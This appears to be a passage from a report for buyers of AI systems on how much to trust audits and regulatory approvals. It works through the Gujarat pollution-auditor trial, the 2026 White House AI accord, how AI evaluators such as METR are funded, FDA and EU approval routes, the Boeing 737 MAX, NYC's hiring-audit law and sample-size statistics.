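Factories in India provide evidence on how payment affects audits. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants chose and paid the private firm that audited them. The written safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports.

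Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things together:

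- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

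Near the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

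The new terms changed how audit firms behaved, so the improvement was not due to using different auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported higher pollution under the new one.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but they expect the changes to work best together. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing the work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients, which could undermine the checks. And randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements if the fee were too low.

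#### What a favourable report was worth

The trial's figures also show how much a buyer should discount a report from a dependent auditor. Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the limit, but the colleges found that 56% were. If all the false readings favoured the plants, about a third of the passes were false and auditors hid roughly 65% of violations. Under the new system, about one pass in twelve was false and auditors hid about 14% of violations.

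Suppose the insurer's auditor does enough work to discover untrue figures nine times in ten, but then hides 65% of what it discovers. It would report untrue figures only 0.90 × 0.35, or 32%, of the time. Starting from the insurer's 30% doubt about the vendor's figures, a clean report leaves:

chance that the figures are untrue = (0.30 × 0.68) ÷ (0.30 × 0.68 + 0.70) = 23%

The chance of a bad agent is then 0.23 × 0.40, or 9%. That is worse than the 7% after a limited check by an honest auditor, and not much better than the 12% with no audit. If the auditor hides only 14% of what it discovers, the chance falls to about 4%. So an insurer that can afford only one improvement may gain more from changing who picks the auditor than from paying the current auditor for a more thorough check.

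Nobody has measured how often AI auditors hide what they find, and they may do so much less often than the auditors in Gujarat did. Several AI auditors are nonprofits whose reputation depends on their candour, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries. AI audits have no equivalent of the legal pollution limit, which made a false pass easy to recognise. An auditor who writes a vague conclusion about "adequate safeguards" has more room to be lenient without saying anything false.

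### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI may choose their own auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, and engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the monitoring too. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

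The accord is voluntary. It creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no common testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so auditors who start in December may at first have few agreed standards to audit against.

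The four commitments do not specify who pays the auditor or whether the auditor may publish. Reports go to the company's own board. Unless a company arranges something better, it will choose the auditor, pay it and decide what the public learns. That arrangement would score 2 for control, the same as Gujarat's old system, but Gujarat's plants had to send every audit to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down.

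Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a loophole because it doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under its terms, a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

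Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would profit if companies had to buy from accredited firms. Desai is still right about the gap. But Gujarat's auditors passed dirty plants even though they were certified. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, which matters in a new field, but an accredited firm still wants its client to hire it again. Desai's proposal for independent reviews is closer to what worked in Gujarat, especially if the reviewers repeat a random sample of the tests without warning.

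### Who pays AI auditors now

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

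Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and lets it in voluntarily, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

Accenture, a consulting company, is also an evaluator at Anthropic, but on different terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An unfavourable report could put Accenture's joint business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its audit fee.

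Potential commercial ties also matter. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer. Transluce, another of the four, cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

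Pressure on employees can also make an audit less independent. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 believe it dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever side is right, an auditor will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to it.

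#### METR's refusal of payment

METR has taken no funding from AI companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier companies. It does accept a significant amount of free access to their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. Its money comes mainly from donors, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

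Because METR refuses payment, it would not lose a fee if Anthropic disliked a report. It could still lose its access, which may be worth more to METR than money. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale gives a 2 to a firm that the company pays and a 3 to an auditor with enforceable access, and METR falls between the two. Records that only Anthropic controls earn a 1, so an assessment that relies on them would get an overall grade of 1 despite METR's financial independence.

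#### The case for letting companies pay

Donations will not pay for every AI audit that is needed. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says METR must compete for staff with the companies it assesses, which can afford very high salaries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donors may pay for an audit of Anthropic but are unlikely to pay for one at a firm that sells software for spoiled-food claims.

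It is fair for a company to pay for checks on the risks it creates. Client-paid audits are normal in financial accounting, where their defenders can point to professional standards, outside inspection of auditors and the threat of lawsuits. Donors who fund audits have opinions too, and a foundation that worries about AI may prefer to fund evaluators who share its worries.

Some governments are making company-funded audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The legal duty and the public summaries settle part of what the accord leaves open, but the developer still commissions the auditor.

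The Gujarat trial suggests a compromise, since its central fund separated paying auditors from choosing them. AI companies could pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator or independent body could assign auditors, set their fees and have a second auditor repeat a sample of each one's tests. An auditor would have little reason to please a company that could neither hire nor dismiss it. The trial did not test a levy, however, because it used money the researchers had raised.

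A customer can do something similar without waiting for a law. The insurer could make its purchase conditional on an audit, choose the auditor and pay it directly, and write the auditor's right of access into the contract. The vendor would then have no say over the auditor's income. But if the insurer's managers have already promised their board savings from automation, they may want a favourable report as much as the vendor does. The insurer should also have someone outside the project recheck a random fifth of the auditor's cases, and tell the auditor in advance.

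## Finding out what a regulator has verified

Vendors often say that a regulator has approved their system. People use "approved" for at least five different acts, and only two of them involve checking whether the vendor's evidence is true. A buyer may still take approval to be better than any audit, because a vendor can't fire a regulator or stop paying it.

### Five acts that people call approval

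The table shows what each act would mean for the agent that settles food claims.

| Act | What the regulator does | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Lists the system, usually from the vendor's own description | The agent exists |
| Permission | Allows its use, often with conditions | Using the agent is legal within those conditions |
| Acceptance of data | Reads the vendor's results and judges whether they are good enough | The results are adequate if they are true |
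| Reanalysis or inspection | Recalculates the results from raw data, or compares them with original records on site | The results survived a check that could have exposed errors |
| Testing | Runs the agent on claims that the regulator chose | The regulator has results of its own |

Only the last two acts produce regulator-verified evidence. A regulator may perform several of the five acts for one system. Regulators grant some permits after months of testing and others after receiving a completed form.

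Registers are often the least informative source on what a regulator has verified. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, but it relies on the agencies to report their own tools (City & State New York, 2026). The European Union's database of AI systems will include some systems that their providers have decided are not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and authorities can ask to see it, but nobody has to check it before the system goes on sale.

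A regulator that issues a permit has made a decision, but not necessarily one about reliability. Utah, for example, says its agreements with AI companies are not endorsements.

The remaining acts differ in how much they lower the chance of a bad agent, as an example with invented rates shows. The insurer began with a 30% chance that the vendor's figures were untrue, which left a 12% chance of a bad agent. An official who only reads the vendor's file notices untrue figures 20% of the time, and one who recalculates the results from the logs notices them 60% of the time. If the official finds nothing wrong, the chance of a bad agent falls to 10% after reading and 6% after recalculating.

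Testing does better still, even on a small scale. The regulator's 60 correct claims left a 13% chance of a bad agent when they were the insurer's only evidence. If the insurer considers them together with the vendor's file, it starts from 12%, and the result is:

chance of a bad agent = (0.12 × 0.16) ÷ (0.12 × 0.16 + 0.88 × 0.74) = 3%

A regulator with little money can achieve a lot by running a few of its own cases through a system that the vendor has already tested on thousands.

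### Reading the public record

To find out what the regulator did, a buyer should read the regulator's decision document, not the vendor's press release, and note who did each piece of work. "The company conducted a study" followed by "we find the data sufficient" means that the regulator accepted the company's data. Reanalysis usually leaves traces, such as a recalculated figure that differs from the company's, and an inspection has a date and a place. If the regulator tested the system, somebody should be able to say how many cases it used and where they came from.

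A medical device's reference number can also help, because its first letters indicate how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the device. DEN means the agency classified a new kind of device, K means it cleared the device because of its similarity to an existing one, and P means premarket approval, the strictest route. A company that calls itself "FDA registered" has only put itself and its products on an FDA list.

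If the documents don't make clear what the regulator verified, it is safest to assume that the regulator did the least its wording allows. The vendor can correct that assumption by producing the inspection report or test results.

### The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if untreated. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take two photographs of each eye and upload them. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to come back in 12 months to be screened again (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). A specialist will catch a false alarm, but a patient who is wrongly cleared may not be screened again for a year.

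Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind this decision. The company, IDx, paid for it, and Michael Abràmoff had founded IDx, so the starting point was no better than for most vendors' studies. The design took much of the control away from the company:

- The FDA gave advice on the design, the outcomes to measure and the statistics before the trial began.
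- A contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived, maintained it during the trial, and kept the images and results from IDx until the data were final.
- A specialist centre in Wisconsin decided which patients had the disease. It used better images, which certified photographers took with another camera, and its readers did not see the system's answers.
- The people operating IDx-DR were existing staff at ten doctors' offices. They had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

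The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Disease here means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% or lower | 77.5% or lower |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
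| Correct results | 173 of 198 patients | 556 of 621 patients |
| Observed | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Lowest value compatible with the data | 81.1% | 86.5% |

The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the system's results were above both. But the statistical test compared the results with lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial therefore showed with high confidence that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%, because a system that catches only 81% could have produced these results by chance. The specificity result was comfortably above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

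Missing data could have hidden failures. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no usable verdict from the Wisconsin centre and another 33 got no result from IDx-DR. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the result if the system had been wrong about everyone without a verdict. Sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, so the trial would still have passed. Vendors rarely publish this kind of worst-case calculation, but a buyer can ask for it.

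The system cleared 581 patients, including the 25 whose disease it missed, so about one cleared patient in 23 had the disease. It flagged every patient whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade. Of the 238 patients it flagged, 65 did not have the disease. The trial had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and almost a quarter of those analysed had the disease. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about half of the referrals false alarms.

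An almost identical version of the system had caught 97% of cases in a set of laboratory images. The drop to 87% in the clinics probably had several causes. The Wisconsin centre saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, and novices took the software's photographs. The laboratory images had also gone through more selection. A regulator that had accepted the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100 instead of 13. Eye specialists had caught between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that used the same grading scale, so 87% may still be an improvement on current practice. However, this trial did not directly compare the system with specialists.

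#### What the FDA allowed and what it checked

The authorisation, like the trial, covers only adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The label warns doctors that the system does not test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, and that a patient who gets no result needs a new test or a specialist. The second warning matters because 10 of the 33 patients without a result had retinopathy. IDx also had to specify in advance how large a software change would require a new submission to the FDA. Mukundan and colleagues recommend this kind of bounded use. They also give retinopathy detection as an example of a claim that evidence can support well, because the disease leaves visible signs in the photographs.

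The FDA also examined the software's documentation, including its hazard analysis and its protection against hackers. But neither the decision summary nor the FDA's (2018) letter to IDx mentions officials running the software on their own images, recalculating the results or visiting a clinic. They may have done some of this without publishing it. The public record shows that the FDA influenced the design of the test and then accepted the results.

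IDx-DR's evidence is therefore closer to audited than to regulator-verified. It is still very good, because IDx could not have falsified the results without help from the contractor that held the data or the centre that graded the eyes.

### Clearance by similarity

Once IDx-DR was on the market, later devices could use the FDA's easier 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a buyer looking for the original clinical trial may have to go back several products, or may find that there never was one.

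The amount of new evidence varies widely. In June 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company reused data from 850 participants in the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Running two versions on the same images is a good way to compare them, but the trial's results had been public for almost four years, and the record does not identify the data the company used to develop the new version. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the developers had already learned from the test images.

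When the same company wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight doctors' offices in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company publicly registered the outcomes and statistical tests and again took advice from the FDA. A rival, AEYE Health, also went through the 510(k) procedure but tested its system on 531 people. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists thresholds of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and results of 93% and 91%. A number beginning with K therefore doesn't rule out a trial, so a buyer has reason to look for one.

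Retinal systems are probably better tested than most, because the rules the FDA wrote for them after IDx-DR require clinical data. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked at 521 FDA authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA results they never published, but a hospital can't use those to judge whether a device suits its patients.

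In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty devices (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls mostly affected products with little or no clinical evaluation. This suggests, but does not prove, that companies were discovering faults after launch that a trial would have found. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so sales volume or stricter reporting may explain part of the pattern. A recall can also be a minor software update.

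### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. In most cases the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, will carry out this assessment itself. Where the law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has designated.

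The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The table gives the new dates.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric AI, such as face recognition, that fully follows official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
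| Biometric AI that does not fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to a product does not automatically mean a notified body must assess it. If the law on lifts or toys lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow official standards, they may still do so, but only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. Machinery is no longer part of this system, and the Commission is to add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machines.

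A buyer can often tell which procedure a company used from the CE mark, the label that declares conformity with EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark with no number means that the company assessed its own system. The company's declaration of conformity should also name any notified body involved and describe the procedure.

Even a notified body's number does not mean that the body tested the system. The body examines the provider's technical documents and quality management, and has to run tests itself only if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it. The provider also normally chooses and pays the body, an arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander say is typical of third-party algorithmic audits. The result therefore counts as audited evidence. A public authority's assessment of a police face-recognition system could count as regulator-verified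 if the authority did more than read the documents.

Some systems will have no assessment. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there unless its design changes significantly, although Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems for public authorities are treated differently. The same rule covers new copies of an old model, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2029 should ask when the first copy went on sale. The agent that settles food claims isn't on the high-risk list, which covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so the insurer can't expect this part of the Act to provide an assessment.

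#### What the Commission may test

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under different rules and don't need approval before release. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

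The 2026 amendments also strengthen the Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office's powers include investigations, inspections and recurring penalties, according to National Law Review. The Commission will be responsible for the outside assessment that some of these systems need before sale. This will probably affect few products, mainly biometric ones.

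These powers let the Commission check models, but they give a provider no evidence until the Commission uses them. The statement "Our model is subject to evaluation by the European Commission" is true of every general-purpose model on the EU market, so a buyer should ask whether the Commission has evaluated the model, which version it evaluated, and what it found.

### Self-certification and type approval of vehicles

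In the United States, car manufacturers have for decades certified that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator that collects Waymo's crash reports, does not approve cars before sale. It buys and tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards were developed for equipment such as brakes and airbags, so a manufacturer's certificate is little evidence of how well a car drives itself.

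In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A technical service, which may be a private company, usually carries out or witnesses the tests. The authority also checks that the factory's vehicles continue to match the approved type. Type approval finds some faults before vehicles reach the road, whereas self-certification gets new technology to customers sooner and relies on the threat of recalls.

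Neither method is well suited to automated driving, because a car that passes twenty manoeuvres on a test track may still fail one that wasn't tested. In January 2026 a United Nations working party agreed draft rules on automated driving systems and sent them for adoption that June. The rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case and show that it manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's life. Track and public-road tests check parts of the safety case, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on them after sale.

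The UN prepared two versions of the rules, one for countries with type approval and one that also suits countries with self-certification. Two manufacturers could therefore write equally detailed safety cases to the same standard, and an authority might examine only one of the cases before the cars went on sale. A buyer can't tell from the claim "meets the UN requirements" whether an authority did so.

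### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator's certificate can also depend on checks that the manufacturer did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, authorises employees of companies such as Boeing to check on its behalf that parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing pays them, and they work among the engineers whose designs they check.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new conventional software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but the FAA's engineers did not fully understand the final version. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed,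 killing 346 people.

The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

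An airline that relied on the FAA's certificate in 2018 had no simple way of knowing which findings came from the FAA's staff and which from Boeing's, because the certificate looked the same either way. For MCAS, the airline was in effect relying on reported evidence, even though the FAA had issued the certificate.

The FAA did far more of the work itself before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. It reviewed the redesigned software, which compares readings from two sensors, and had its own pilots test the software. A law passed that December requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The law also limits the FAA's power to delegate work on critical design features before it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

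### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City required independent audits, but almost nobody checked whether they took place. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first anywhere to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

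The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not examine whether the tool picks good employees. So a published audit does not show that the tool is fair, and it is even weaker evidence that the tool is reliable.

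For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law applies only if an employer's tool replaces a human decision or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published report ignored the law or has no such tool.

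The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to find the offenders. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints and received two. The number of complaints is a poor measure of compliance, since rejected candidates seldom know that an algorithm was involved. Complaining was also hard. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, says that when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent only three to the right place.

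In its one attempt to check for itself, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Before the Comptroller's review, a city official could have truthfully said that the regulator had inspected 32 employers and found nearly all of them compliant. That would have counted as regulator-verified evidence, even though the department's finding was badly wrong. So a regulator's check deserves the same questions about thoroughness as a private auditor's.

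Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The number of violations the department finds without waiting for a complaint will show whether it has kept that promise.

### When regulators have to rely on others

Officials could fairly reply that they have no choice. A city department that mainly handles consumer complaints employs few people who can analyse a hiring algorithm. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. The EU's 2026 amendments call for enough permanent expert staff at the AI Office, but leave the funding to later budget negotiations. The FAA and its predecessors have also delegated certification work for decades, and flying has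 become much safer in that time.

Regulators can therefore leave some of the work to others, despite what happened with the 737 MAX. The evaluation of IDx-DR depended on outsiders at least as heavily as the 737 MAX's certification did, but IDx could not change its software or see the results during the trial, and the people who judged the answers did not work for the company. The FDA also helped design the test, which takes much less staff time than running one and prevents the company from choosing an easy one.

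A regulator that relies on others' assessments also needs surprise rechecks like those in Gujarat. If it repeats one assessment in five, an assessor who falsifies a single report has a 20% chance of having it rechecked. For an assessor who falsifies ten, the chance that at least one of them is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Rechecks therefore work well against notified bodies and audit firms, which write many reports. A vendor with one product and one report has only a 20% chance of being rechecked, so the penalty has to be heavier. The rechecks also have to be done competently, unlike those in New York.

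Changes to a system need separate attention, because people tend to examine a system closely at the start and then trust it. MCAS became dangerous through changes that Boeing made after first describing it to the FAA. IDx's written protocol for software changes is a better arrangement, as long as somebody outside the company sometimes checks whether a change the company called minor was minor.

Finally, the regulator should publish who did what. For the insurer's agent, one page would be enough.

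The FAA has a simple way to keep checking a company it relies on. After the 737 MAX crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that each new MAX needs before delivery, which confirm that the aircraft is safe and matches the approved design. In September 2025 it let Boeing start issuing them again, but only in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. If inspectors consistently find more defects in the FAA's weeks than in Boeing's, the agency will have good reason to take the work back.

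## Calculating how many test cases are enough

A regulator can test an AI system carefully and still learn too little if it runs too few cases. In the insurance example, the 60 claims that the system got right in the official's test were compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, five times the insurer's limit. This is an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%.

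### When the system makes no mistakes

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong. It gets one decision right with probability 1 − p, and n independent decisions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, the result is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

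| Cases without a failure | Upper bound | Failures this still allows in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

The 95% means that if the agent's failure rate were above the bound, a clean record of this length would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound. To calculate the chance that the agent is good, the insurer also needs an estimate from before the test, such as its 40% chance of a bad agent.

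### When the system makes some mistakes

If the agent makes k mistakes in n cases, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer mistakes is 5%. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly i mistakes:

chance of i mistakes = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. A spreadsheet can add up the chances from i = 0 to k and find the right p. For a quick answer, replace the 3 in the rule of three with a larger number:

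| Mistakes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number to divide by n | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

The vendor's 60 errors in 10,000 claims give an upper bound of 0.74% on the error rate, if the figures are true. The auditor's 7 errors in 1,000 give an upper bound of 1.3%, which is above the insurer's limit of 1%.

The insurer was still right to find the audit reassuring, given its assumption that every agent gets either 0.5% or 3% of claims wrong, because 7 errors in 1,000 claims are far more likely at the lower rate. But real agents can have other error rates, and the audit cannot rule out 1.2%. If the agent kept getting 0.7% of claims wrong, the auditor would need a little over 3,000 claims to bring the upper bound on its error rate below 1%.

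### A gate of 250 prescriptions

A gate is a result, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before it is given more authority. Legion Health, which is allowed to renew psychiatric prescriptions by AI in Utah, must pass one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI passes only if the physician agrees with it more than 98% of the time.

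The rule requires more than 98% agreement, so Legion can disagree with physicians on at most four of the 250 requests. Four disagreements are 1.6% of the requests, but the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is 3.6%. An AI that passes may therefore disagree with physicians almost twice as often as the rule's 2% suggests.

The gate correctly counts the AI's own decisions, because the physician judges what the AI proposed. Counting prescriptions after the physician's corrections would overstate the AI's accuracy. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this "masking" and gives the example of an agent that is right 67% of the time but appears to be right 90% of the time when a reviewer catches 70% of its errors.

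The binomial formula also shows how often a gate lets different systems through. The table compares Legion's gate with four invented ones.

| Requests, and disagreements allowed | Upper bound after a bare pass | Passes if the true rate is 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, none | 5.8% | 61% | 36% | 13% |
| **250, up to 4 (Legion)** | 3.6% | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| 250, up to 1 | 1.9% | 29% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
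| 1,000, up to 19 | 2.8% | Over 99% | 47% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000, up to 12 | 1.9% | 79% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

Legion's gate usually stops a system with a true disagreement rate of 4% and lets through most systems at 1%. A system at 2% has a roughly even chance of passing. This uncertainty near the pass mark is unavoidable, however many test cases the gate uses.

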